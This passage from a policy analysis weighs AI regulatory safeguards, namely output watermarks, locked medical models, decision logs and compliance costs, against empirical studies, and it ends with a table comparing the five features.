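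A forger can also use a model that adds no mark, so marks are likely to work best against accidental deception, such as when someone shares an AI-generated picture without knowing what it is. Marks may even make unmarked fakes more convincing, because people might assume that a picture without a mark is real. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), where warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning.

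Using a watermark and metadata together protects against more kinds of editing than using either alone. But even a very durable mark will not reduce deception if websites don't display a label.

### Locked models

Locking a medical model protects patients from an update that makes it worse. *AEGIS* demonstrates the danger with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The initial model identified about 72% of patients with sepsis. A new version that the researchers trained on deliberately corrupted data identified only 43%, and their system blocked its release. The experiment shows that a test before release can stop a bad update, but it does not measure how often bad updates would occur in practice.

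A locked model can still fail when its input data change. In the same demonstration, the model already in use failed when the researchers severely distorted the incoming patient data, although nobody had changed the model. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* reports that radiology and pathology models also typically lose accuracy when used with different equipment, laboratories or patients.

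Accuracy can decline over time as well. Davis, Lasko and colleagues, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), followed models, built with 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals, over the next nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk but increasingly overestimated that risk. A doctor who treated everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

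Whether a locked model is safer depends on how fast its performance declines and how often updates to an unlocked model go wrong. Suppose a locked sepsis model loses 2 percentage points of sensitivity a year, so that it averages 3 points below its original level over three years. An unlocked model updates every month without testing. It keeps its original sensitivity except after a bad update, which lowers sensitivity by 29 points until the next month. The unlocked model would be worse on average only if more than about 10% of its updates were bad. A maker could avoid most of the loss from both causes by testing each update and releasing it promptly. A predetermined change control plan permits this for changes the maker foresaw.

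Hospitals can also detect some changes in their patients quickly. *AEGIS* tested its monitoring method on real data from two hospitals. The method detected every batch from the other hospital once a batch contained 500 patients, with no false alarms at the chosen threshold. A locked model with this monitoring is therefore safer than one that the maker leaves alone after approval, although the method detects only changes in the patients' data, not changes in how those data relate to the disease.

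### Can a useless feature become valuable?

A feature that protects nobody today may make later safety work much easier. This argument is strongest for logs and saved model versions, because a company cannot recreate records it never kept. If researchers in 2028 find a better way to detect automation bias, a company with two years of detailed decision logs could apply it to them immediately. But the logs won't help if the company never uses them or if they leave out the necessary details.

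The argument is weaker for explanations and marks, because a developer can often add them to a finished system. A company that waits could also choose a better technique.

Routine compliance may also build useful skills. A team that traces its data, lists its risks and tests each version for a regulator has to learn how the system can fail. Companies seem to need those skills. Several of the eight experts interviewed for *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) said that organisations lacked the expertise to use explanation tools properly. But a team may only learn to write better documents. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training show that instruction does not automatically produce good oversight.

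### Does compliance displace safety work?

Critics of early compliance argue that it takes time and money from work that would protect people more, as when an engineer spends a month on a report for an auditor instead of testing the system. An expert whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would adopt "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". That would take effort for little benefit, but the interviews did not measure how companies divided their engineers' time.

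In the 2019 experiment, managers who read about a general AI law moved part of their planned budget from training and software to strategy. This is a kind of displacement, but the budget categories did not separate safety work from other work, and these managers also attached more importance to safety.

Rogers's study of medical devices, which measured actual harm, found that hospitalisations fell after the FDA removed a review. Rogers attributes the fall to companies' greater exposure to lawsuits. The results fit that explanation better than the alternative that companies moved their effort from paperwork to safety. If compliance had been displacing much safety work, the 2015 deregulation should also have improved safety, but it produced no detectable improvement.

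A direct test would compare companies that a rule covers with similar companies that it does not, and measure hours of safety testing and rates of harm before and after the rule. It would also have to separate compliance duties that are safety work, such as testing a model before release, from those that are not, such as rewriting the same test results for three authorities.

### The five features compared

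The costs of removal below are rough judgements that include new approvals as well as engineering.

| Feature | Harm addressed | Strength of evidence | Cost of removal | Does strictness matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Wrong or unfair decisions | Good evidence that people miss many errors; mixed evidence on overall benefit | Moderate if other software depends on the approval step | Yes: independent judgement and easy overrides matter more than a compulsory click |
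| Explanations | Errors that reviewers miss; decisions that people cannot challenge | Good evidence of little average benefit for reviewers; little evidence on challenges | Low for a separate tool; high if the developer chose a simpler model to make it explainable | Yes: an explanation of the actual decision is more useful than a general description |
| Logs | Repeated or gradual failures | Clear examples from investigations, but the benefit is indirect | Low in engineering terms, but the company loses records it cannot recreate | Yes: a log for each decision can reveal problems that a log for each batch hides |
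| Marks on AI output | Deception by artificial content | Good evidence that some marks are removable; little evidence of less deception | Low for metadata; high if the developer trained the mark into a published model | Partly: several layers survive more editing, but websites must also show a label |
| Locked models | Harmful updates | Plausible protection, shown mainly in simulation; good evidence of decline over time or in new settings | High, because a model that keeps learning needs new evidence and approval | Yes: locking is safer with monitoring and planned updates |
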